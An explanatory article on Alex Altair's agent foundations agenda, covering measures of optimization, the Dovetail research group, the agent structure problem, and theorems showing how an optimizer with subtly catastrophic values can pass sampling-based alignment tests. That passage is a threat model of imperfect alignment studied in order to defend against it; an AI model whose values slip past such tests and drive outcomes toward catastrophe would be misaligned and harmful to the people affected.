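# Alex Altair's research agenda on optimization and agent structure

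## What the agenda asks and how it has been pursued

Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety, look for mathematical definitions of concepts such as agency and goals so that they can settle questions about powerful AI systems by proof. Alex Altair has worked in the field as an independent researcher since the beginning of 2022. In June 2023 he described his plans in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, a post on LessWrong, the forum where much of the field publishes. He studies optimization, which is roughly the process of steering the world toward a small set of outcomes, and agents, which are roughly the things that do this by modelling the world and choosing what to do. He now does this work with a small group called Dovetail.

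Altair was wary of calling the plan an agenda because, to him, the word suggested that he meant to do these specific things for years, expected results and perhaps belonged to an organisation. He compared the stage of his work to the start of a PhD, estimated his level in mathematics as about halfway through the first semester of graduate school, and wrote that he drops a task as soon as he decides it is no longer valuable. He had no university post, but according to Dovetail's *Contributors* page he has been a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of agent foundations began.

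A state is a complete description of a system at one moment, and the system's state space is the set of all states it could be in. Much of the work described below splits the world into a policy, which is anything that turns observations into actions, and its environment, which is the part of the world that the policy observes and acts on. A policy can have any internal structure, so a thermostat and a person both qualify. A world model is information in a system from which one could predict features of its environment. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes, and a utility maximizer picks the action with the highest expected utility.

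### The nine questions

Altair uses a loose, changing collection of problems to direct his theorizing, which numbered nine in 2023. He picks problems whose answers would plausibly help with the risk from AI and which he could plausibly solve with the tools he has.

Five of Altair's questions are about optimization. He thinks people recognise optimization when they see it, as a system's state being steered into a smaller region of its state space, and he wants a formal definition that gives satisfactory answers on the standard examples. He also asks how to measure objectively whether optimization is happening inside a system, how much of it there is and what it is for. Another question is whether someone could tell from a single state that it will lead to optimization later, since an engineer inspecting an AI system before switching it on has only a snapshot. He also asks whether optimizing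 systems fall into clearly distinct types, some perhaps more dangerous than others.

The last of the five is whether a powerful optimizing system could have a reach, or "domain", that stays inside boundaries its designers chose. Altair compares optimization to potential energy, since both are a capacity to change the future, and engineers know how to contain potential energy. He wants a theory that answers this question because it would help people build systems that affect only what they are supposed to affect. He would also rather people used less powerful AI as a tool for upgrading their own minds, and such a tool has to stay in its domain. He does not expect a good future to come from one AI that works out human values and maximizes them. *Agents are dangerous*, a page of Dovetail's wiki, argues that agents are harder to contain because only an agent's world model limits its domain, so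 it can plan to change whatever it can model. The page also says that nobody knows how far this holds for systems that are only approximately agents.

Two questions are about agents themselves. Altair roughly pictures an agent as an entity that does something like maximizing a utility function, with something like a world model and something like a boundary through which inputs and outputs pass. The first question is what exactly each "something like" means. The second, which led to most of the later work, is how to prove that a process that succeeds in a wide range of worlds must be built like an agent. This seems true because such a process would have to find out which world it is in and choose its actions accordingly.

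The remaining two questions connect the theory to the real world. The first is whether particular properties of our universe would make for a richer theory of optimization and agents. Altair names locality, conservation of energy, non-decreasing entropy, and ergodicity (roughly, that a system's average over a long time matches its average over all its states). The second is how to determine whether a machine-learning system is, or contains, an optimizer or an agent. An answer could be used directly in safety tests of real systems.

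A commenter on the post doubted that the central concept, optimization, was worth the effort. The commenter argued that interest in it had peaked around 2019 and 2020, with a paper on learned optimization by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, and had faded because researchers got little out of it. The commenter said that a large language model counts as an optimizer on several levels at once, including in its training and in how it adapts to the text in front of it, but thought that little followed from this. By some definitions, the commenter added, even a rock is optimizing. The commenter also argued that crisp distinctions between types exist only among very simple systems. On this view, anything intelligent enough to matter will be complex, and people can model a complex system in many ways, none of them completely right.

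The point about the rock is less damaging than it looks. If a definition counts a rock and a person as optimizers to the same degree, it doesn't do what Altair wants it to do, and that is a reason to want a better definition. The complaint about crispness has force against his question about types, but less against his question about measurement, since he asks *how much* optimization is occurring and can accept an answer in degrees. The commenter also worried that lead scientists at the big AI companies pick their favourite theories and are unlikely to be moved by theoretical arguments from outside, a concern about influence that no theorem can answer.

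### Why theory, and what the proofs are for

Altair accepts that most sciences progress through experiments, prototypes and better instruments. But he thinks theory is unusually important for AI because humanity may get only one chance to build a powerful system that is safe. His models for such theory are Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about moving bodies, and the Church–Turing thesis, which let them understand what computers can and cannot do. He adds that people are building advanced AI anyway, so a second group must study the systems being built, and experiments remain essential for that group.

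Altair uses proofs to understand how systems behave, not to produce an artificial general intelligence that is proven safe. He thinks one more person would do more good by helping to slow the development and deployment of AI than by joining his line of work. He attributes his own choice to do theory to being comparatively good at it.

### Method and tools

Altair describes the field as pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on the basic objects of study. Confusion is normal in such a field, so his guiding principle is to remove his own. He then tries to remove other people's, because explaining an idea exposes the gaps in it, and if he can never convince anyone that he has understood a concept, perhaps he hasn't. Next he looks for a formal definition that people will agree captures the intuition, tests it against examples, and finally proves theorems. The theorems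 should have implications for the real world, even if only through a long chain of approximations.

Altair keeps a list of examples that a new theory should be able to handle. The 2023 list has numerical optimization, a ball rolling down a hill, a bottle with its cap on (the water stays in) and one without (the water can spill), an ideal gas at thermal equilibrium, biological evolution, humans, AI systems real and hypothetical, "oracle" AIs that only answer questions, and the entire universe. A new theory should clear up the confusing examples without spoiling the explanations of those already well understood. The ball and the bottle cap are good tests because it is so unclear what to say about them. Both end up in a narrow set of states, but few people would call a bottle cap an agent.

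He draws on three bodies of mathematics:

- **Probability theory**, in the Bayesian form where probabilities express degrees of belief. He uses it to ask whether a concept such as optimization is inherently a matter of chance, or of some observer's beliefs. He also counts here the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which connects consistent preferences with maximizing expected utility.
- **Computability theory**, the study of what any step-by-step procedure can do. Its offshoot, algorithmic information theory, measures how complex a thing is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Altair's reason for caring is that an agent can only predict from a world model it can compute, and can only pursue preferences it can compute. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, comes from this field; Altair finds it insufficient for his purposes but useful as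 a comparison.
- **Dynamical systems**, the study of states that change over time by a rule. He started out knowing almost nothing about it and kept asking questions whose answers led there.

The third matters because Altair said he was mostly interested in *embedded* agents, which are part of the world they act on, and a dynamical system can contain a representation of an agent in its state. But when he and a team tried to make the problem precise in 2024, they kept policy and environment separate, partly because embedded versions seemed substantially harder.

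One commenter asked "what are your feedback loops?" and wondered whether a researcher could do better than waiting a few years to see if the work was going well. Another replied that founding a field is unlike ordinary science, and that a researcher under pressure to show quick and legible progress will drift to whatever is easy to measure. This commenter cited Einstein, who sensed something odd about light at sixteen and had nothing to publish for about ten years. The first commenter granted the danger but thought it premature to worry about overdoing feedback loops when the request was only that people try to have them at all, and added that Altair was plausibly already doing what made sense. Altair logs his time, reviews it periodically, and repeatedly asks himself whether his ideas could still in principle apply to machine learning. He runs all of these checks on himself, though, and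 the Einstein example is weak evidence because it was picked from the people whose long confusion led to a discovery.

### What Altair leaves out

Altair's most contentious exclusion is experiments, which the next part covers. He also excludes the brain, because he wants to know what optimization means before studying the most complicated optimizer in existence. Game theory and functional decision theory (a theory of rational choice developed at MIRI) are core topics in agent foundations, but he leaves them out because MIRI has covered them comparatively well and they have never much interested him.

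Altair also leaves out the specifics of neural networks. He does not train any, and at this stage he does not try to prove theorems about the transformer, the design behind current language models. Far more people already work on that. A commenter was puzzled by this, since knowing how current AI works should help in modelling real AI agents unless Altair expects a wholly new kind of AI. Altair replied that he does not expect one. He wants to help work out which AIs people *should* build, and for that he wants to understand the whole space of possible agents. He argued that because people formed the arguments that AI could be catastrophic before neural networks were obviously useful for anything, the danger must come from general properties of intelligence and agency, not from something peculiar to neural networks. The arguments about those properties are so far intuitive, and he wants to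 make them formal. He acknowledged that this might sound like someone who cannot build a safe bridge and sets out to study all possible configurations of matter. He thinks his case is different, but his comment does not really establish why.

### The dispute over experiments

In 2023 Altair wrote only that he was unclear about the role of experiments, and that running one just to tick a box would be dishonest. *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (Altair, 2025) gives his full argument. Scientists usually see a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it, but he thinks AI reverses the situation, since people know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and want to know which phenomena will follow. More data would not help with that, he argues, because people don't yet understand the data they have. There are no powerful agents to experiment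 on, and creating them for that purpose would be too dangerous. He writes that existing models don't display the phenomenon he wants to study, though he grants that researchers with other questions can usefully experiment on them.

Altair cites the theory of computation as a precedent. Archimedes could not have worked it out, because nothing in his life suggested the idea of a computing machine. But Altair thinks people in Charles Babbage's day could have done so if they had needed to, without first inventing the transistor. People designed the first fully general programming languages before building fully general computers, and they have worked out a lot of the theory of quantum computing before building the machines. Agent foundations researchers have lived among agents all their lives, and he thinks this gives them enough experience to work out a theory of agents.

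The highest-scored reply, from an anonymous reader outside the field, disputes nearly all of this at length. The reader argues that theorists need experiments to find out whether a mathematical framework corresponds to anything, because for every model that captures a real system there are many similar-looking ones that don't. The reader also rejects the claim that there is nothing to experiment on, since humans are available, as are cheap AI models that are somewhat agentic and somewhat intelligent. If a theory of agency can't explain anything about either, the reader sees no reason to trust it about the first really powerful systems, which will probably be just as messy. Finally, the reader objects to using computation as a precedent. Computation turned out to have a clean mathematical definition, but many other intuitive notions never got one, so the comparison assumes without argument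 that agency is like computation in this respect.

Another commenter, aysja, answered with a list of concepts that came largely from thinking: Einstein on simultaneity, Galileo on relativity, Landauer's limit on the energy needed for computing, and Turing machines. The commenter also pointed out that most experiments are forgotten too, and that counting failures ignores how much the successes were worth. The anonymous reader replied that such theories became reliable only after people had tested them against observations and thrown out the ones that failed. The critic had quoted the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo warning against treating intelligence like physics, but Ngo commented in the thread that he now held a view close to the one he used to criticise.

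Altair partly conceded the point in his reply. He said that by "experiments" he had meant things like training a small network, not all contact with reality. He wrote that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world, and that once he has a theory that makes strong claims, he will work out concrete ways to apply it. "But I don't even have one yet," he wrote, so there was nothing to check. Nate Showell compared the field to string theory, saying that it had chosen a subject that can't be tested. Altair answered that he wants a theory that can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

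That last answer is in tension with his dismissal of existing models. If present models do not display the phenomenon, it is hard to see how a theory of it could make predictions about them. Both can be right only if agency comes in degrees and present models have some of it, but then the critic is right that they are worth looking at. The dismissal also depends on how capable models were in August 2025, so it gets weaker with every generation. Altair's reply that there was nothing to check was fair when he gave it, but it no longer holds once the group has theorems, as it did by 2026.

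The thread did not settle whether agency is like computation. Two readers doubted Altair's claim that Turing was trying to build better computers in 1936. They understood him to be solving a problem in pure logic, and Altair admitted he was unsure. The correction supports Altair's argument in that Turing needed even less contact with machines than he had supposed, but it removes his example of someone reaching a practical goal by this route. Mateusz Bagiński, who had worked with Altair the year before, found the point about programming languages persuasive. He still thought that a theory of agents might turn out more like the study of complex systems, where people prove some neat things and have to simulate the rest. The question seems best left open. A sympathetic essay that November, *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, defends thought experiments as the quick, low-effort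 way to search for definitions. That is a good reason to start with them, but other methods are still needed afterward.

### From one researcher to a group

Altair did not give dates for individual results because any date would have felt to him like a lie, but he used the PhD comparison to set a rough timetable. By the end of his third year, he should have something that could coherently be written up as a paper, even if few people noticed it. By the end of his sixth, he hoped to have a substantial body of results, including negative ones. Counting from early 2022, those years end around the start of 2025 and 2028.

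Altair first tried leading other people in early 2024, at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers join a research project for about three months. His six teammates worked a few hours a week on what he calls the agent structure problem, the question of when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. That April, Altair published *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, which does not yet contain a theorem or even a conjecture because the project was too short to produce one. One of the six teammates, Alfred Harwood, was a physicist who had just finished a doctorate, and he now leads Dovetail with Altair.

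In September 2024 Altair advertised for a collaborator in *Work with me on agent foundations independent fellowship*, offering $25 an hour for about 20 hours a week over three months. The money came from a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks. Fourteen people applied. He interviewed four and took three, who joined a member of the earlier team to make four fellows. The group became Dovetail around this time. Altair wanted it to be defined by a research programme rather than by its members, and he had more problems than he could work on alone.

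His *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (March 2025) records that by mid-February he had spent about $24,000 on the fellows' pay, for roughly 1,000 hours of research. The fellows had written four explainers of existing work, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces. They had written no papers, essentially because he did not think there were results to put in them. Getting people up to speed had again taken most of the three months, and because he had let all four choose separate projects, he could not keep up with the technical side of each. When he weighed the evidence for and against his own ability, he listed this against it: "In 3 years of research I have not produced a result."

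Altair missed the first of his two deadlines, by his own account. It is less clear how much that shows. A thousand hours is about half a year of full-time work for one person, and much of it was spent learning the background. One of his stated aims for the explainers was also to train the people writing them. Altair called the lack of output partly a "skill issue", since he knew of others who had produced comparable work in three months.

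Larger funding came that summer from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative research. In August 2025 Dovetail invited applications for a ten-week fellowship that could be extended for a year, paid at a full-time rate of £36,000. The group would have roughly four to six people besides Altair and Harwood. The fellows gave public talks as the cohort finished in January 2026, and Altair announced them in *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion*. Santiago Cifuentes presented a paper on which agents must contain world models, and another talk was about a structural feature that robust policies share. Results of this kind had been expected about a year earlier under the 2023 timetable.

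Dovetail then advertised another ten-week fellowship for 2026, with world models as the theme. Pay rose to £30 an hour, equivalent to £62,400 a year, but the conditions were stricter. Applicants had to live in the UK, and the terms of the ARIA funding required everyone to finish by mid-August 2026. Any extension depended on further funding, and it is unclear whether the group has found any.

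## What optimization is and how to measure it

When Altair began studying optimization, he decided that he first had to understand entropy. The textbooks and explainers he tried mostly covered entropy as used in particular fields, so he wrote his own account, *Introduction to abstract entropy* (2022). In a footnote, he briefly summarizes the link as "optimization is a decrease in entropy", but warns that the phrase hides innumerable subtleties.

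### Entropy as counting

Altair defines the entropy of a state as the number of bits needed to single it out from all the states the system could be in. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that cuts the possibilities in half. Three such questions single out one of eight equally likely states, and each of N equally likely states has an entropy of log₂N bits. If some states are more likely than others, a state with probability *p* has an entropy of log₂(1/*p*) bits. This definition doesn't depend on heat, energy, or laws of motion. A Rubik's Cube that could be in any of its states has about 65 bits of entropy. If you know the cube is one turn away from solved, only 12 states remain, and the entropy is about 3.6 bits.

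Steering a system into a small set of states is the same as lowering its entropy, since fewer questions are then needed to identify its state. But entropy depends only on the size of the set. A machine that always leaves a Rubik's cube in one particular jumbled state lowers its entropy exactly as much as a machine that always solves it, so something other than entropy has to specify which small set counts as success. Altair similarly argues that low-entropy states are rare because short labels are rare (there are only two one-bit labels and four two-bit labels), and that people give the short labels to tidy states because those are the ones they care about.

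### Adding an ordering

In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), Altair describes optimization as a system's state moving up an ordering over time. The ordering ranks every state against every other and allows ties. It doesn't record how much better one state is than another, and it needn't reflect anyone's preferences. For a ball in a crater, the ordering is that lower is better.

The measure comes from *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky takes the fraction of all states that rank at least as high as the one the system reached, and the score is minus the base-2 logarithm of that fraction. If a system has 1,024 equally likely states and ends in the fourth best, then 4 of the 1,024 states, or 1 in 256, are at least as good, so the score is 8 bits. Each additional bit means that half as many states are at least as good as the one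 reached. Altair calls this score absolute optimization. It equals the entropy of the full set of states minus the entropy of the set of states at least as good as the one reached, which in this example is 10 − 2 = 8 bits.

The number of bits of optimization can differ from the number of successes. If you flip three coins and want as many heads as possible, three heads score 3 bits, but two heads score only 1 bit, because half of the eight possible outcomes are at least that good.

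A system can reach a high score without anything optimizing it. If the system would have reached the 64th-best state with no optimizer present, it would have scored 4 of the 8 bits anyway. In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, also from 2023, Altair therefore subtracts a default. He compares the change in score from start to finish with the average change over a chosen set of starting conditions. If the system starts at rank 512 (1 bit), it gains 7 bits with the optimizer and 3 without, so he attributes the difference of 4 bits to the optimizer.

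The score is only as objective as the choice of default. Altair illustrates this with an imaginary cloudy planet where space probes keep rolling together after landing. An observer who expects a probe to stay where it lands would measure many bits of optimization, while one who knows that the planet has craters would measure almost none. He accepts that the more an observer already knows about a system, the less optimization the observer will measure in it.

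The choice of ordering raises a harder problem, because if every ordering is allowed, someone can put whatever state a system ended in at the top and declare the system a strong optimizer. Altair answers this in *Draft: Detecting optimization* by comparing it to coin flips. Any particular sequence of 20 fair flips has a chance of about one in a million, but only some sequences make people suspect the coin. Twenty heads does, because "this coin always lands heads" has some prior plausibility, while "this coin was built to produce exactly this jumble" has almost none. Similarly, an ordering made up after the fact should get a tiny prior. Altair makes this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures a state by the length of the shortest program that describes it. A final state is suspicious if that program is short.

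This seems to explain correctly why people aren't fooled. It is incomplete as a method of detection, because no procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and because the argument that optimizing for *any* computable criterion would lower it appears in the draft only as a note for an unwritten section.

### Three other accounts

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) starts from robustness instead of improbability. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve from any point in a broad basin of starting states toward a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If you overwrite the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong one. His other main example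 is a building crew in a sealed chamber. If someone removes a wall at night, the crew puts it back the next day. Flint's definition doesn't separate the thing optimizing from the thing being optimized, though he does ask how cleanly the two separate in each system. He also asks how easily a small change would give the system a new target. Changing a few memory registers can send a robot somewhere else, but no comparably small change will make a ball in a valley settle elsewhere.

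John Wentworth, another agent foundations researcher, builds on both Yudkowsky and Flint. He defines optimizing as reducing the average number of bits needed to describe the world in a fixed code. If the code gives short descriptions to worlds that contain a finished house and long ones to worlds that contain piles of lumber, building the house shortens the description.

He then shows that this is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. Given a utility function *u*, he assigns each outcome *x* a probability proportional to 2 to the power *u*(*x*) and uses the best code for those probabilities, so the length of the description of *x* is a constant minus *u*(*x*). With three outcomes of utility 0, 1 and 2, the lengths are about 2.8, 1.8 and 0.8 bits, so each unit of utility shortens the description by one bit. The average length is the entropy of the world plus the mismatch between how the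 world is likely to turn out and what the code was designed for. When the entropy can't change, optimizing means making the world resemble a particular model. One reader objected that utilities can be unlimited while a description can't be shorter than zero bits. Wentworth's answer is to measure lengths relative to a reference point, which works but means that they are no longer simple counts of bits.

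mattmacdermott (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, hoped to do for optimization what Claude Shannon had done for information, which was a vague idea until he gave it standard measures. The post reviews several proposals in a setting where someone chooses actions to bring about outcomes. In the discussion that followed, Altair defended using orderings alone. An agent does need numbers, he argued. Suppose the states run from A (worst) to E (best), and it must choose between a gamble on B or D and a riskier gamble on A or E. The ranking doesn't settle that choice. But natural selection and gradient descent (the method of repeatedly stepping downhill on an error score) never face such choices, so he saw no need for utilities in a theory that has to cover them. A reader replied that if a ball gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, those frequencies might serve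 as a kind of utility. Altair said that he works with deterministic systems, where there is a single trajectory and no "how often".

### The test cases

A ball rolling downhill counts as optimization on nearly all of these accounts, and Altair accepts that. He treats optimization as the weaker and broader concept, and when a reader suggested that even a solar flare would qualify, he agreed that it probably would. It matters more whether an account distinguishes the ball from something more impressive. Flint's account does, because a ball alone recovers from a push but stops at a barrier, while a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom will lift it over. Yudkowsky's score and Wentworth's description length are the same in both cases if the ball ends up in the same place. Altair would measure robustness separately, by changing parts of the starting state and seeing how much optimization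 remains, though he doubts that a single number can capture it.

The bottle cap is a harder case. A simple before-and-after comparison gives it a score of zero, because water that stays in the bottle hasn't moved up any ordering and its description hasn't become shorter. Altair's subtraction gives the cap a positive score if the water would have spilled without it, since the default is then a fall down the ordering. But the comparison has to be with uncapped bottles, because among capped ones the cap again scores zero. A commenter on the draft thought that this missed the point, and that a cap isn't an optimizer because it stops keeping the water in when its surroundings change. The cap isn't an optimizer under Flint's definition either, since spilled water doesn't return to a capped bottle and the basin is therefore no bigger than the target. Flint's verdict is closer to ordinary intuition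 here, but Altair's number is also useful because it measures how much difference the cap made.

A measure of optimization should give a gas at equilibrium a score of zero. The gas returns to equilibrium after almost any disturbance, so it has the broad basin of attraction and the ability to recover that Flint requires of an optimizer. It fails his definition only because its target isn't small, since nearly all arrangements of the molecules count as equilibrium. Someone who described the gas only by its pressure and temperature would see a single target state and might call it an optimizer, so Flint's account depends on the level of description. Yudkowsky's measure avoids this problem by counting the detailed states. However, a state picked at random has an even chance of scoring at least one bit, which is one reason Altair cares more about changes in the score than about the score itself.

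Evolution has no written-down target and no single location. Altair points out that if you destroyed any one square mile of the Earth's surface, life would eventually fill it in again, which is the kind of recovery Flint describes. Under every account, it is hard to say what the target is. Yudkowsky's and Altair's accounts need an ordering of states, Wentworth's needs numbers as well, and mattmacdermott's setting needs someone to choose actions, which evolution doesn't have. None of the accounts handles all four cases well. Flint's comes closest to including the right systems, but it has no common unit for measuring how much optimization is happening.

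### The obstacle from physics

In all of these accounts, many starting states lead to a few final ones. This can't happen for the universe as a whole, because the fundamental laws of physics are reversible, meaning that two different states never lead to the same later state. So 1,024 possible starting states always lead to 1,024 possible final states.

A short calculation gives the same limit for the ordering-based measure. If the rule for a system's motion is reversible, running it only shuffles the states. When all starting states are equally likely, the average score therefore stays the same, and any gains from some starting states are offset by losses from others.

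Optimization must therefore lower the entropy of one part of the world and pay for it elsewhere or use something already in place. Daniel C, who has been working with the researcher Aram Ebtekar on algorithmic thermodynamics, distinguishes three ways to do it:

- **Dumping waste heat.** The surroundings gain the entropy that the optimized part loses. The ball belongs here, since without friction to carry off its energy it would roll up the other side and never settle.
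- **Measuring and remembering.** Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper, lets gas molecules through a small door in one direction only, until they are all on one side. A molecule on the right may have started there or come through the door. Because the laws are reversible, some record of which one happened must survive, and it ends up in the demon's memory.
- **Using what the agent already knows.** Suppose a particle is on the left or the right with equal chance, and the agent's memory already holds which. The agent can move the particle to the left if it is on the right. The particle's entropy falls from one bit to zero, and nothing else gains any. The total was one bit all along, because the particle and the memory held copies of the same bit.

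The demon first copies information into memory and then uses it. It is limited by how much blank memory it has left. Daniel C argues that this limit must be an objective fact about the memory, because a demon can't gain or lose the ability to work when an observer changes their mind. Ordinary entropy depends on somebody's probabilities, so he measures the entropy of a single state by its Kolmogorov complexity instead. A demon whose records follow a pattern can compress them to free up space. Likewise, an agent can compress waste heat before releasing it, provided the heat hasn't yet mixed with the surroundings.

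This gives Altair's idea about Kolmogorov complexity a physical meaning, because compressible states take little work to clear up. The objectivity is conditional, however, because the length of the shortest program depends on which universal computer runs it. Daniel C relies on arguments that the difference is small for any realistic pair of computers.

### Keeping optimization inside a boundary

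Altair asks whether an optimizer's reach can be contained. *Domain-limited optimization*, a page on Dovetail's wiki, hypothesizes that people could safely build optimizers that are very powerful in one part of the state space and leave the rest alone, much as electricity stays in its wires. Some systems might also stay within bounds only temporarily, just as a metastable state can last for an extremely long time before ending.

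No one has yet formally defined the boundary of a domain or proved that a strong optimizer would stay within one. The simplest definition, which requires that an optimizer have no effect outside its domain, probably can't work because the optimizer would have nowhere to put its waste heat. A usable definition has to separate harmless side effects from steering.

The group has proved more about what happens without a boundary. Winter Cross's *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?* (2026) is an informal account of theorems from Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Researchers train an agent until its values pass a test of similarity to human values, and then let it optimize the world. An optimizer, in this model, is anything that shifts probability toward states the agent values, and puts all of it arbitrarily close to the agent's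 best as its power grows without limit. The agent's values are catastrophic if every such optimizer, from every starting distribution, drives expected human value down to the lowest level possible. The theorems concern three tests:

| What the test guarantees | When catastrophic values can still pass |
|---|---|
| In a finite world, agent and humans disagree on at most a fraction β of states | If humans rate no state as perfect, whenever β allows even one disagreement. Each perfect state raises the number needed by one, provided humans use at least three different ratings |
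| In a continuous world, they rarely disagree by more than a small tolerance | Always, however strict the test |
| The agent values everything humans value, but may trade one thing off against another differently | Partial catastrophe is possible exactly when some state that can't be improved in one respect without loss in another is bad by human standards |

The proof for the continuous world copies the human values and adds a very thin spike at the worst state, so that the agent likes that state best. The spike can be thin enough for any sampling-based test to miss. In a finite example, two railway switches have four possible settings. Humans rate three of them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, 0. The agent agrees on the first three but rates the crash 1. With one standard kind of optimizer and all settings equally likely at first, expected human value starts at 0.5.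 It is about 0.49 at power 1 and about 0.26 at power 10, and it approaches zero as power grows without limit.

In the example for the trade-off test, a restaurant agent cares about both meals served and customer satisfaction, but it can still sacrifice satisfaction completely. Total catastrophe under this test requires the set of possibilities to have a shape that Cross and colleagues themselves call unnatural.

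These results show only what *can* pass a test. Cross told a commenter that they don't establish how probable a catastrophe is. The spike is also a contrived function that training might never produce. In a follow-up post, *The Probability of an Event under a Simplicity Prior*, Cross shows that even if we assume training favours simple functions, the choice of universal computer can make the probability of catastrophe as large or as small as one likes. Daniel C's appeal to realistic computers might rule out the extreme cases, but someone would have to work out which computer corresponds to a real training process. The theorems also concern unlimited power, so they don't give the level of power at which harm begins. A test would work if it guaranteed that the agent's values were close to human values at every state, because the agent's favourite state would then be nearly the best for humans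 too. Cross doubts that anyone could guarantee this in practice.

Cross and colleagues conclude that people should limit how hard a system optimizes. They point to quantilizers, which choose at random from, say, the best sixteenth of the options instead of taking the best one. On Yudkowsky's scale, this guarantees about 4 bits of optimization and no more. It makes any option at most 16 times as likely as a random choice would, so landing on a thin spike stays improbable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a theorem that supports limiting a system's capabilities. Unless people specify an enormous amount of information about what they want, a sufficiently capable maximizer brings about catastrophe, but if its capabilities are suitably constrained, even a crude objective can lead to better outcomes than the status quo.

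A quantilizer limits how strongly a system optimizes, whereas Dovetail's hypothesis would limit only what the system can affect. Cross's theorems don't test that hypothesis, but they suggest that a powerful optimizer with slightly wrong values could still drive its own domain to the worst state available there. The boundary would therefore protect people only if they could live with that state.

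## Whether behaving like an agent requires being built like one

Yudkowsky's score and its rivals measure what a system does to the world. The agent structure problem is about how the system works inside, which matters because a system that behaves like an agent on tested inputs may not do so on others. According to *Behavior versus structure*, a page of Dovetail's wiki, a system with the structure of an agent will behave like one in general, so the structure is dangerous.

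### Garrabrant's question and Wentworth's problem

*Agent structure problem*, another page of the wiki, traces the question within agent foundations to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI. He asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, but thought the real task was to define both terms so that the implication is true without being trivial. It would be trivial, for example, if agent-like behaviour were defined as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce. He mostly expected that good definitions don't exist.

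The obvious counterexample is a giant lookup table, which lists an action for every possible sequence of observations and computes nothing. The philosopher Ned Block imagined such a machine in 1981, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses its usual name, "Blockhead". Garrabrant answered that someone has to fill in the table, and perhaps only an agent can. His longer conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to your attention. The last possibility covers a program that prints every possible table, because picking out a good one may take an agent.

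A commenter asked about the Sphex wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, and suggested that the wasp might be only part of an agent, with evolution having done the searching. The commenter argued that if a "world model" can be anything that carries information about the world, and "search" can be any process that yields information about outcomes, then it is almost certain that behaving like an agent requires being built like one, because reaching a specific outcome requires information about it. Garrabrant wanted to include evolution, but he suspected that it can't get far beyond the wasp without producing an agent inside the organism.

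In 2021 Wentworth proposed a research programme on what he called selection theorems, which describe the kinds of internal structure that natural selection, machine-learning training or economic competition will favour across a broad class of environments. Coherence theorems are an existing example. They show that an agent chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility if no other strategy does at least as well as its own in every possible world and better in some. Many of them assume that the agent has no internal state, which is false of people and of many trained AI systems. The theorems also don't show that the agent represents a utility function internally, since it could make the same choices without doing so.

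In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth described the theorem he wanted. It would show that if a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small part of their state space, then it very probably contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system gets larger or optimizes harder. Thomas Kwa, who had written the first version of this statement, offered $5,000 to anyone who made it precise and proved it before Wentworth did, or who disproved it and proved a well-motivated weaker version. Kwa planned to reduce the prize to zero over about a year.

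Wentworth defines a search process as a part of the system that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range, returns a plan for achieving it, and exchanges almost no other information with the rest of the system. It need not try every action. The world model is a separate part that takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. He gives no credit for a proof that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts. He would accept a proof in any mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a disproof would have to rule out all such frameworks.

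Commenters proposed counterexamples to the claim. A nuclear bomb robustly changes its surroundings without planning, but it scatters them into a large set of states. One reader added that a bomb does the same thing wherever it explodes, so the theorem could require actions that fit the situation. A pathogen released into a large population steers people toward coughing, but only until immune systems adapt or people develop a vaccine, so it isn't robust. If the pathogen evolves in response, then natural selection does the steering, and the commenters found that case the most confusing. DNA holds information about the environment, and selection does something like very short-sighted planning, but it is a stretch to call these a world model and a search process. Wentworth considers it fair to add conditions to the premise, but adding one for every counterexample risks producing the empty version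 of the claim that Garrabrant warned about.

Another objection concerned the conclusion. Suppose an agent first builds a world model by gradient descent and then uses gradient descent to find a plan. Someone could replace it with a program that starts with an arbitrary plan and repeatedly adjusts it. At each step, the program samples many candidate world models, scores how well each fits the observations, and changes the plan to suit them, giving more weight to those with better scores. It should converge on the same plan, but it never stores a best model or even a distribution over models. It still checks models against observations, so it arguably does some modelling, but not in the separate part that Wentworth's definition requires. Good performance alone therefore probably doesn't guarantee the structure Wentworth wants. The commenter conceded that this program generally needs more computation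 and thought it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version must separate modelling from planning.

### Altair's template for a theorem

In 2024 Altair and his AI Safety Camp team set out what a theorem on this question would need. They provisionally describe agent structure as a world model that starts out uninformed and learns from observations, a planning module that uses the model to predict the outcomes of candidate actions, and a representation of values used to select the preferred outcome. This description is meant to cover many imperfect designs as well as ideal utility maximizers.

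The environment is in some state *s*, and the policy has some memory *m*. For simplicity, each observation and each action is a single bit. One time step goes as follows:

1. The environment produces an observation, *o* = obs(*s*).
2. The policy updates its memory to *m*′ = update(*m*, *o*).
3. The policy takes an action, *a* = act(*m*′).
4. The environment moves to a new state, *s*′ = step(*s*, *a*).

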